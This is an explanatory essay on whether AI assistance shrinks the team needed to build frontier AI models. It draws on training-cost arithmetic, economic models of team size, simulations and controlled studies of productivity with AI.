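# Whether AI assistance shrinks the team needed to build frontier AI systems

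## What building a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models with large staffs and enormous computing power. Since 2025 they have also handed much of the work to agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor and a computer cluster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil reported that one researcher had trained a large coding model with agents' help. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, an article for the Chinese site DoNews, took this as proof that such training no longer needs a big team. Whether that is right depends on which parts of the work need people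 and what a small team is trying to achieve.

### From data to release

Most accounts divide model building into two stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, a model learns to predict text and code. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found this division too simple for tracking automation, because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every stage, and listed more than sixty tasks instead. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the job with little or no human involvement. The step from 3 to 4 probably matters most for team size. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. One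 person can supervise several tasks at once but can hardly join the pieces of several. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective.

Building a frontier model starts with data. Specialists gather web pages, code and books, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to train on. This work often improves a model more than anything else and is among the least glamorous jobs in the field, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. It is also easy to divide, so a company can easily add people to it. Agents can write the code that collects and filters the data, but finding out which mixture makes a better model takes experiments, which need chips.

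Meanwhile, researchers choose the network's architecture (its internal layout) and test changes on small models before trying them on a big one. The rule of thumb is to use the smallest model that gives reliable results. Anthropic reported that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose what to pursue. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas.

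A large training run then has to work on a cluster of many thousands of chips, which takes specialized engineering. Engineers split the model across the chips, tune the kernels (small programs that perform each calculation on a chip) and restart the run when hardware fails. An incident at Anthropic suggests that agents can take over some of this work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same work would have taken a person two to three days. Companies choose their best examples to publish, but this was a live failure rather than a test.

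Pretraining involves a lot of waiting and monitoring. A laboratory makes only a few large runs a year, so every improvement has to be ready in time for one of them, and somebody has to make the final choice of architecture and data. According to Interconnects, adding people to that job seems impossible. During the run, the team tracks the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, and steps in when it changes abnormally. Marin, an open project that documents its training, ran into instability some 70,000 to 80,000 steps into the run for its 32-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and the team had to change the recipe midway. An agent can monitor the loss day and night, but a laboratory has good reason to want a person to decide whether to alter a run when weeks of cluster time are at stake.

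Post-training is cheaper, and a team can improve it continuously, but it has also become more elaborate. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the standard recipe in 2022 and 2023 as a single pipeline: show the model good answers, train a second model to score answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. By 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one, which gives people more parts to fit together. To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialists: one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

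Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and had more than twenty authors, who evaluated about 1,000 model versions. Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach now that it exists, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Because this estimate doesn't depend on AI agents, some of the apparent effect of AI assistance on team size may instead reflect the long-standing difference between inventing a method and following one.

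All of these stages involve evaluation, because without tests a team can't tell whether a change improved the model or the result was chance. Tülu 3 had about ten target evaluations, while frontier laboratories have hundreds. Agents can run evaluations, but designing good ones is harder for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on research work for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to invent new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

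Releasing a model adds safety testing and then the work of keeping the service stable, along with sales, support and legal work. According to Interconnects, the people who train models are a minority of the staff at the leading companies, and the most successful companies keep the core modelling team small as the rest of the company grows. Comparing a start-up's five researchers with OpenAI's entire staff therefore exaggerates how far the team has shrunk.

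The core stays small because dividing work, sharing information and fitting the pieces together take time and reduce output. Raffel writes in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams. One group decides what to train and how, engineers supply the infrastructure, others supply the data, and the post-training team takes over at the end. Each handover can go wrong, and agents might remove some of them by letting one person do several of these jobs. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers found engineers becoming more "full-stack", or able to succeed at tasks outside their usual expertise. But someone who directs dozens of agents also has to fit their work together, so some coordination will probably still be needed.

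### People, compute, data, money and published knowledge

Of the inputs to all this work, compute is the easiest to put a number on. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

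cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves; they assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 25% utilisation, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours to train on chips with the peak speed they use, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

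That covers only the final run. R&D compute is all the computing power a developer uses for final training runs and for research, including experiments and discarded models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates have wide error bars, and they are shares of spending rather than of FLOP, which matters because a dollar usually buys fewer FLOP in experiments than in final training. If a tenth is typical, the developer of the $22 million run above would also spend roughly $200 million on research and experiments.

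Published knowledge can replace part of that search. A developer who reads what worked elsewhere can skip many experiments that failed. It can also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If these shortcuts greatly reduce the experiments needed, followers should be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

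Whether agents shrink a team also depends on how the inputs combine. Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. An agent that debugs code is a substitute for an engineer who does the same. But both need chips to test their ideas, and to that extent research labour and compute are complements. If the chips are already fully used, extra agents add little, just as another cook adds little to a kitchen where every burner is taken.

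Agents also need chips to run. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer that replaces people with agents spends less on wages and more on compute.

### Same model, moving frontier, fixed danger

Uplift is the factor by which AI help raises what a person or team produces. People who disagree about what uplift does to team size are often answering different questions:

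- Can fewer people build a model of a given quality?
- Can fewer people keep up with the frontier, when everybody there has AI help too?
- Can fewer people reach a fixed dangerous capability, perhaps years after the leaders?

A dangerous capability is a fixed level of ability, such as strong hacking skill, at which a model could help cause severe harm, whether or not the model is at the frontier.

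Suppose 200 researchers build the best model of its year, and it is just good enough to break into a certain company's network. AI agents then quadruple what every researcher everywhere gets done, and there are enough chips for everyone. Fifty people can now build that model, but they can't keep up with the original laboratory, whose 200 researchers still do four times as much work as they do. The fifty can still break into the network using a model the leaders consider obsolete, unless the company has improved its defences in the meantime. A team of ten might be able to build an equally capable model a few years later, once others have published better methods and chips have become cheaper.

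In practice the race is probably less even than this. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. AI help probably accounts for most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that the large companies have stronger models than the public can use and far more compute to run them on. A newcomer that rents a public model may therefore gain less from AI than the leaders do, and could fall further behind even while its own output rises.

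Reaching a fixed level of capability is much easier than keeping up with the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the hacking skill that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Someone who wants that level of skill needs no pretraining team, and perhaps no team at all, because they can download the model. Half a year earlier, they would have had to get it from a leading developer or build it themselves.

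### Few people and a lot of money

A project with a small team can still be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would let five researchers rent about 57,000 chips and run them continuously for a year. Young companies can raise that much from investors. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). The leading laboratories also do not hold all the chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

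A billion dollars is a modest budget for a frontier AI developer. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Five people with a billion dollars would have a great deal of compute per person, but their total would be a small fraction of what their largest competitors have.

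Tülu 3 was the reverse case. It had more than twenty authors and used 100 to 600 chips for four to five months, which would cost at most about $4.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, could apply to the five researchers but not to Tülu 3's larger team. So could an entity-based rule, which depends on features of the developer such as its revenue or research spending.

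## What economic theory predicts about team size

Each person who joins a team contributes work, but also increases the time and output the team loses to coordination. AI agents let each person produce more, but they may make the team's work easier or harder to coordinate, so we can't tell from theory alone whether the best team size gets smaller. It is much clearer that a smaller team can match a result that once took a larger one.

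### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book about managing software projects, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that people and months are not interchangeable. Some tasks can't be split up because each step has to wait for the one before. His example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many people are involved. Similarly, once a large training run has started, extra researchers can't make the chips finish sooner.

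People can share out other tasks, but only if they keep talking to each other. Brooks divided the cost of this into two parts. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and the total cost of that training rises in proportion to the size of the team. Communication between members is worse. If everybody has to coordinate with everybody else, a team of n people contains this many pairs:

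pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Five people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225, so a team with ten times the staff has more than a hundred times the pairs. Under Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers take up their colleagues' time before they contribute much.

The formula describes a worst case, which companies avoid by dividing their staff into groups. If 50 people form five groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 235. The semi-isolated teams that Raffel describes at frontier laboratories work roughly like this, although something can go wrong at each handover. Brooks's argument therefore applies much more to how many people can work closely on one thing than to how many a company can employ.

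### How the best team can grow while the necessary team shrinks

A small model shows what AI might do to this balance. Suppose each person produces τ units of work a month (τ is the Greek letter tau) and each pair of colleagues loses c units to coordination. Then:

net output = τn − c × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Someone who joins n colleagues adds τ units of output and creates n new pairs, which lose c × n units to coordination. The team should grow until those two amounts are equal, so the best size is about τ ÷ c. Suppose that before AI, τ is 1 and c is 0.02. The best team then has about 50 people, who produce 50 units and lose 24.5 of them to coordination, leaving 25.5.

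If agents raise τ to 5, an hour of everyone's time is worth five times as much. Because c measures lost output rather than lost hours, it rises fivefold if colleagues spend as long coordinating as before. It would stay at 0.02 only if agents also cut the time each pair spends coordinating by four-fifths. If each pair needs five times as long as before, because there is five times as much work to reconcile, c rises twenty-fivefold.

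| | Output per person (τ) | Cost per pair (c) | Best team size | Output of the best team | People needed to produce 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.02 | about 50 | 25.5 | 50 |
| AI, coordination takes a fifth of the time | 5 | 0.02 | about 250 | 627.5 | 6 |
| AI, coordination takes as long as before | 5 | 0.1 | about 50 | 127.5 | 6 |
| AI, coordination takes five times as long | 5 | 0.5 | about 10 | 27.5 | 8 |

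The best team size can grow fivefold, stay the same or shrink to a fifth of what it was, but in every case six to eight people can match the old output. A team that small has few pairs of people, so even a large increase in the overhead per pair reduces its output only slightly.

Those six to eight people may not be able to compete at the frontier, because their rivals have agents too. If coordination takes as long as before, six people produce 28.5 units while a rival team of 50 produces 127.5. If agents make coordination much quicker, the rival can expand to 250 people and produce about twenty times as much as the six. The small team comes close to the best possible output only if coordination becomes much slower, in which case eight people produce 26 units and the best team produces 27.5. Even then, a large company could run five separate teams of ten and produce 137.5 units in total,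 if the work divides into five independent projects.

Taking salaries into account makes it somewhat more likely that AI increases the best team size. The fiftieth person in the original team adds only 0.02 units, and no company would pay much for that. If each person costs the equivalent of half a unit, the best team before AI has about 25 people. With agents, and with coordination taking as long as before, it has about 45, because each person produces far more for the same pay. This calculation leaves out the price of running the agents, which would lower the second number.

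### Specialists and the burden of knowledge

In the example, people are as productive alone as in a team, so output per person is highest in a team of one. Real teams exist partly because specialists are better at their jobs than generalists. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published in 1992) modeled this advantage in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*.

They imagine a product that requires a great many tasks, none of which anyone can skip. All workers start out identical. In a team of n, each member takes 1/n of the tasks, spends more time on each, and gets better at them. Output per member is:

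y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of working in a team of n people with general knowledge H, and C is the coordination cost per member. Both rise with n. C covers misunderstandings, shirking, and the temptation to demand concessions from colleagues who can't finish without you. A team is the right size when one more member would raise B and C by the same amount.

In the version Becker and Murphy work out in detail, B is proportional to n^θ, where θ (theta) measures how much a worker gains from time spent learning a particular skill. If θ were 0.2, doubling the team would raise each member's output by about 15% before coordination costs. They illustrate coordination costs with pediatricians, most of whom don't specialize in a single childhood disease. A pediatrician who specialized would know more about that disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would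 have to visit several doctors to find out.

Becker and Murphy assume that greater knowledge increases the gain from adding another specialist, so teams get larger as knowledge grows. They point to medicine, where probably no more than 15% of doctors specialized in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of American doctors by the time they wrote. The economist Benjamin Jones similarly argued in *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009) that as a field's knowledge grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. They respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly, so they need more collaborators. Jones used this to explain why doctorates have lengthened and why academics increasingly work together.

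AI agents could reverse this trend, because an agent has some knowledge of nearly every specialty. A researcher who has never written a kernel can ask an agent for one. When everyone can call on a specialist's skills, there is less benefit in specializing, which lowers θ in Becker and Murphy's model and makes the optimal team smaller. But agents also help the whole field discover things faster, which raises H and favours larger teams.

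Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who can't tell a correct kernel from a subtly wrong one still needs a colleague who can, or at least a reliable test. Such tests often exist for well-documented work, and agents have plenty of examples of it to learn from. Tests and examples are scarcer at the frontier, so specialists should stay valuable there for longer.

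### Inside the company or outside it

Becker and Murphy count people as members of one team even if they work for different companies. By that measure, a five-person start-up that rents its chips and starts from another developer's open-weight model belongs to a team of thousands. AI may therefore reduce the number of people on the payroll without much reducing the number whose work goes into the model.

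In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) explained why some of this cooperation happens inside companies and some through markets. Buying from others is costly because the buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But as a company grows, managing people costs more, and the person in charge makes more mistakes in assigning them to work. A company expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

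By this argument, better technology could make companies either smaller or larger, though people often use it to predict that they will shrink. An AI agent could compare cloud providers, inspect a data supplier's samples and draft the contract, which would let a small team buy what it once had to hire people to do. But an agent can also track changes across a large organization and warn two groups when they are about to break each other's code, which makes a big company cheaper to run. Coase thought the telephone and telegraph would tend to enlarge firms because they made it easier to manage people in different places. He added in a footnote that the telephone would have the opposite effect if it reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of managing people within the firm.

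The same condition applies to agents, and its results may vary with the kind of work. Renting chips is already a fairly standard transaction. The search for a better training recipe is harder to contract out, because a contractor who learns the recipe can take it to a competitor, and a cheaper contract doesn't reduce that risk.

Coase also measured a firm's size by the transactions it organizes, not by its number of employees. If five people direct a thousand AI agents to do work they might otherwise have bought from twenty suppliers, they run a large firm by this measure. His theory could therefore be right about AI companies growing even if their headcounts fall.

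### The part that stays human

So far τ has simply gone up, as if agents helped equally with everything. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, describes what happens when they help with only part of the work. If agents speed up a share p of a project by a factor of N, the project as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing code, running tests and fixing failures, and 10 spent deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI agents do the first part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If they do it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even infinitely fast agents can't get it below 10 days as long as people still do the deciding and judging at their old pace.

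The effect on team size depends on whether several people can share those last 10 days. If ten researchers can each judge a different set of results, a large team still finishes faster, and agents make that advantage matter more because judgement is now most of the remaining work. If each decision has to wait for the result of the previous one, extra researchers have little to do and a small team is almost as fast. Laboratories probably face a mixture, because many small experiments can run at the same time but the final recipe for a big run is one decision. The 10 days could also shrink if agents became better at choosing experiments, which Anthropic has reported as one of Claude's weaker points.

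*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) combines Amdahl's law with Brooks's law. It models a task as a long series of decisions, some routine and some novel. A decision is novel if the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output and correct errors. Under these assumptions, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much effort. In one simulation, where 30% of decisions are novel, much more capable agents cut the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units.

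For a team, Liang gives the time needed to finish a task as:

time = hE ÷ n + (β + γτ)n

E is the number of decisions, h is the human effort each still requires, and n is the number of people. The first term falls as more people share the work. The second rises by β + γτ with each additional person. β is the effort of keeping people's intentions consistent, and γτ is the effort of integrating their output, which grows with τ, the speed at which each person can produce with agents. The best team size is the square root of hE ÷ (β + γτ).

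Liang then compares a team without AI to one with "frontier" agents that make each person ten times as productive. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18, and the time needed falls from 100 units to 55. In what Liang calls an AI-era version of Brooks's law, agents make large teams less efficient because each person produces more work that others have to integrate.

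The formula determines the direction of this result, but its size depends on values Liang chose. β is 0.5 throughout, while AI raises γ from 0 to 0.1 and lowers h from 1 to 0.1. Most of the drop in team size comes from the fall in h. Even if integration took no effort, the best team size would fall from 100 to 32, because agents do nine-tenths of the work and the task hasn't grown. Integration accounts for the further fall to 18.

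The assumption of a fixed task is therefore the most important one for frontier AI, where developers tend to use extra capacity to attempt more. If the team with agents took on a task ten times as large, its best size would be 58 people, and at thirty times as large it would be back to 100. Liang's figures are a reasonable guide to how many people could repeat last year's project, but a poor guide to how many the next project will employ.

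Liang also writes that five engineers with frontier agents can match fifty without them. Liang doesn't derive this claim, but the paper's numbers support it. Fifty people without AI would take 125 units of time to finish the 5,000-decision task, and five with frontier agents would take 107.5. This result follows mostly from the assumption that agents cut human effort tenfold, so it isn't separate evidence. A team of 18 with the same agents would finish in about half the time the five would take.

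Liang acknowledges that the model could fail, most likely if agents learn during a task, since they would then need less and less instruction as the work went on. It could also fail for work that a machine can check, such as code with good tests, because people might not have to inspect the output at all. In either case, each decision would take even less human effort, making very small teams more plausible, at least for repeating a known result.

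### A simulated software team

In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated software teams week by week over two years. The simulated developers and agents add features, introduce bugs, find some of them, and release the rest to users. For each of 432 scenarios, Herbold used a search program to look for the cheapest team that could keep up with demand. The scenarios differ in the skill of the developers and agents, the price of the agents, the pace of the project, how quickly the code deteriorates, and how much an undetected bug costs.

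Herbold's model includes the communication between pairs that Brooks described. It assumes that every developer spends one hour a week communicating with each colleague, whether or not they use agents. In a team of ten, each person therefore spends nine hours of a 40-hour week on communication. Ten senior developers who need an hour per feature can build at most 310 features a week, which is what Herbold's best team without agents achieves. Herbold considered no team larger than ten, but by the same arithmetic an undivided team's output would peak at 420 features a week with about 20 people. Beyond that size, each added person would increase the team's total communication time by more than the 40 hours they work.

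Agents remove that ceiling. One developer working a quarter of the week with agents can deliver 75 features a week. Only the busiest 5% of the popular open-source projects in Herbold's sample exceed that pace. Without agents, writing 75 features a week would take at least two senior developers or five mid-level ones, not counting the work of finding bugs. In the most extreme scenarios, with 1,000 features a week, three full-time people could supervise all the agents the project can use.

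These results depend heavily on Herbold's estimate, calculated from data on real coding sessions, that a single agent can write 178 features in a working week. One agent could therefore supply the 75 features even if the code had deteriorated as far as the model allows. The developer spends the quarter-week on supervision, which Herbold puts at two and a half hours per agent, and there is little data on whether that is enough.

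The smallest team that can do the work is also not always the cheapest. In Herbold's scenarios, the best teams have more people when bugs are expensive, when the agents are weaker and when the code deteriorates quickly. With capable agents, developers typically spend 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs, while the agents build features and look for errors. In 65% of the scenarios, the best team still spends more on salaries than on agents.

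Excluding the 1,000-feature scenarios, which no human team could manage, teams with agents were cheaper than purely human ones in 71.6% of cases. The share was 98.8% with the most capable agents and 55.6% with the least capable, and it fell to 44.4% when Herbold made the least capable agents far more expensive. Herbold describes the main estimates of what agents can do as optimistic, so the results for weaker agents are worth taking seriously.

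Herbold's model applies most directly to frontier AI in its treatment of expensive mistakes, which make it worthwhile to keep more people. A bad decision in a large training run can waste weeks of cluster time. The comparison is looser in other ways. Herbold's teams receive a steady stream of separate features and don't have to work out what to build. They also never wait for chips, as researchers testing a new training recipe may have to.

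## Studies of people and teams working with AI

How far AI can shrink a team depends on how much more each person gets done with it and whether people then spend more or less time coordinating. Researchers have measured both, mostly in product development, advertising and ordinary software. The controlled experiments support some shrinkage, but much less than the tenfold gain per person that Liang assumed would imply.

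### One person with AI against two without

The closest thing to a direct test of team size is *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), in which staff at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The journal version covers 791 people, who took part between May and July 2024 and submitted 550 solutions. Experts who didn't know which solutions had involved AI scored them from 1 to 10.

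| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The quality figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.37 means a score about 10% higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Once people had AI, working with a human colleague raised average quality by only 0.02. For a typical solution, the company could have used half as many people.

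The best solutions matter more than typical ones in research, and pairs with AI seem more likely to produce them. Pairs reached the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But each pair uses two people. An individual with AI had a 7.7% chance of reaching the top 10%, so if two had worked separately and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one reached it would have been 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%. A second attempt could therefore explain almost all of the pairs' advantage without any collaboration, as long as somebody could tell which attempt was better.

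The experiment also supports the idea that AI makes specialists less necessary. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared. Compared with working alone without AI, employees who rarely develop products did only 0.02 standard deviations better when paired with a colleague from another department, but 0.32 better when working alone with AI.

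Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found a smaller reduction in the number of people needed. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 participants 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Some worked with another person, and the rest with an agent built on GPT-4o that could write text, choose images and chat, but not submit the finished ad. People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people in human pairs. A human pair still made more ads in total than one person with an AI partner, about 7.6 compared with 5.8, so it would take roughly 1.3 people with AI partners to match two people without them.

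Even that comparison may overstate the AI's benefit. Nobody in Ju and Aral's experiment worked alone, so some of the gain may come from not having a human partner. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, while a person working with an agent could submit one immediately. People also sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one, although more of them were about the task.

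Raters scored the ads made with AI higher for text and lower for images than the ads made without it. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, both kinds performed about equally well. The ads made with AI were also more alike. That would be a drawback in research, because a small team whose ideas all come from the same model may explore fewer directions than a large team of people who disagree.

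### Experienced programmers, slower and then faster

Early trials in software produced conflicting results on whether AI helped. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. A year later, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

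That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18% for the returning developers (with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but the returning developers were probably faster with AI, whereas the original group had been slower with it in early 2025.

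The true gain was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI reduces that time by 5%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is 5%.

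Developers would also start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so they could no longer say how long either had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, although it wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models bring "material acceleration". In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These figures are probably too low for the same reasons as METR's, but they suggest that developers had some idea of where AI would help.

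### The gap between felt and measured productivity

Developers were much worse at judging how much AI helped them overall. Before METR's first trial, they expected it to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Many claims about what tiny teams can now do also rest on people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

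People also sometimes underestimate the work they do with AI. At Procter & Gamble, those who used AI produced better solutions than those who didn't, but were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect theirs to rank in the top 10%. We therefore can't correct for exaggeration by applying a standard discount to everyone's estimates.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI changed the value of their work as well as its speed, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if nobody needed the dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in value were lower, at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

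For one of the survey's questions, which was almost directly about team size, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to hire to replace them. Across this and two other questions about the value of current work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. Taken literally, and ignoring coordination, these answers imply that AI would let 25 to 36 people do the work of 50, which is a large reduction but not a tenfold one.

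METR gives several reasons to doubt even these numbers. Its own staff, who know how wrong developers' estimates were in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

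Developers in early 2025 overestimated their speed by about half. If these respondents did the same, their median speedup would fall from three times to two, but nobody has checked whether they did. Averages also hide the results of people with unusual access. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the growth in merged code that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic.

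Teams that keep careful records can also get the multiplier badly wrong. Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026), in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, studied six students who built a tool for explaining unfamiliar code over one academic term. They first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. But they had priced AI use by the token (a fragment of text) when the students had a flat-rate subscription, and had used wages from richer parts of Brazil for the hypothetical team without AI. Correcting both mistakes cut the ratio to 9.9. The corrected ratio still depends on a guess that professionals would have needed 329 hours to do what the students did in 35 logged hours.

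The students estimated that AI assisted with about 95% of the work of writing code and tests, but only 20% of decisions about the software's architecture. Neves and colleagues conclude that AI "reallocated tasks, not headcount". That fits the argument from Amdahl's law that judgement takes up a larger share of a project as agents take over the rest.

### Coordination in software teams

*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites industry reports in which individual gains didn't necessarily help the team if its review and coordination stayed the same. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used data from 2021 and 2022 to compare open-source projects whose developers used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, with projects whose developers didn't. Copilot use was associated with 5.9%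 more code contributions per project, but developers took 8% longer to integrate them, with more discussion among more people. The projects using Copilot still merged more code on time overall.

In the simple model of team size, the best team would shrink from 50 people to about 46 if each pair of colleagues spent 8% more time coordinating. This estimate is rough because Song and colleagues measured how long contributions took to integrate, and some of that time was probably spent waiting rather than coordinating.

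The number of people contributing code to the projects rose by 3.4%, while each person's contributions rose by 2.1%, so more of the extra code came from additional people than from greater individual output. This suggests that more people may want to do work when it gets easier, although volunteers can join an open-source project whenever they like and a company's staff can't.

Copilot helped core developers, who know a project well and control what goes into it, more than occasional contributors. The occasional contributors' code also caused a larger increase in integration time. If agents have the same effect, they should favour a small group who know the whole system over a large group who each know one part. However, Copilot in 2022 mostly completed lines of code, and an agent that can read an entire codebase might help newcomers more.

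People who work in teams don't report that AI has replaced their colleagues. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri et al., 2026) reports a survey of 152 software professionals who use AI tools. Those who used AI more for problems that call for expertise also consulted their colleagues more. In work that involved aligning with others, AI use was associated with better communication but not with how often people talked.

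These are correlations between people's own answers, and teams that already work well together may be better at adopting AI. The survey also misses some effects on team size, because it covers colleagues who are still there but not people a company never hired because an agent could do the job.

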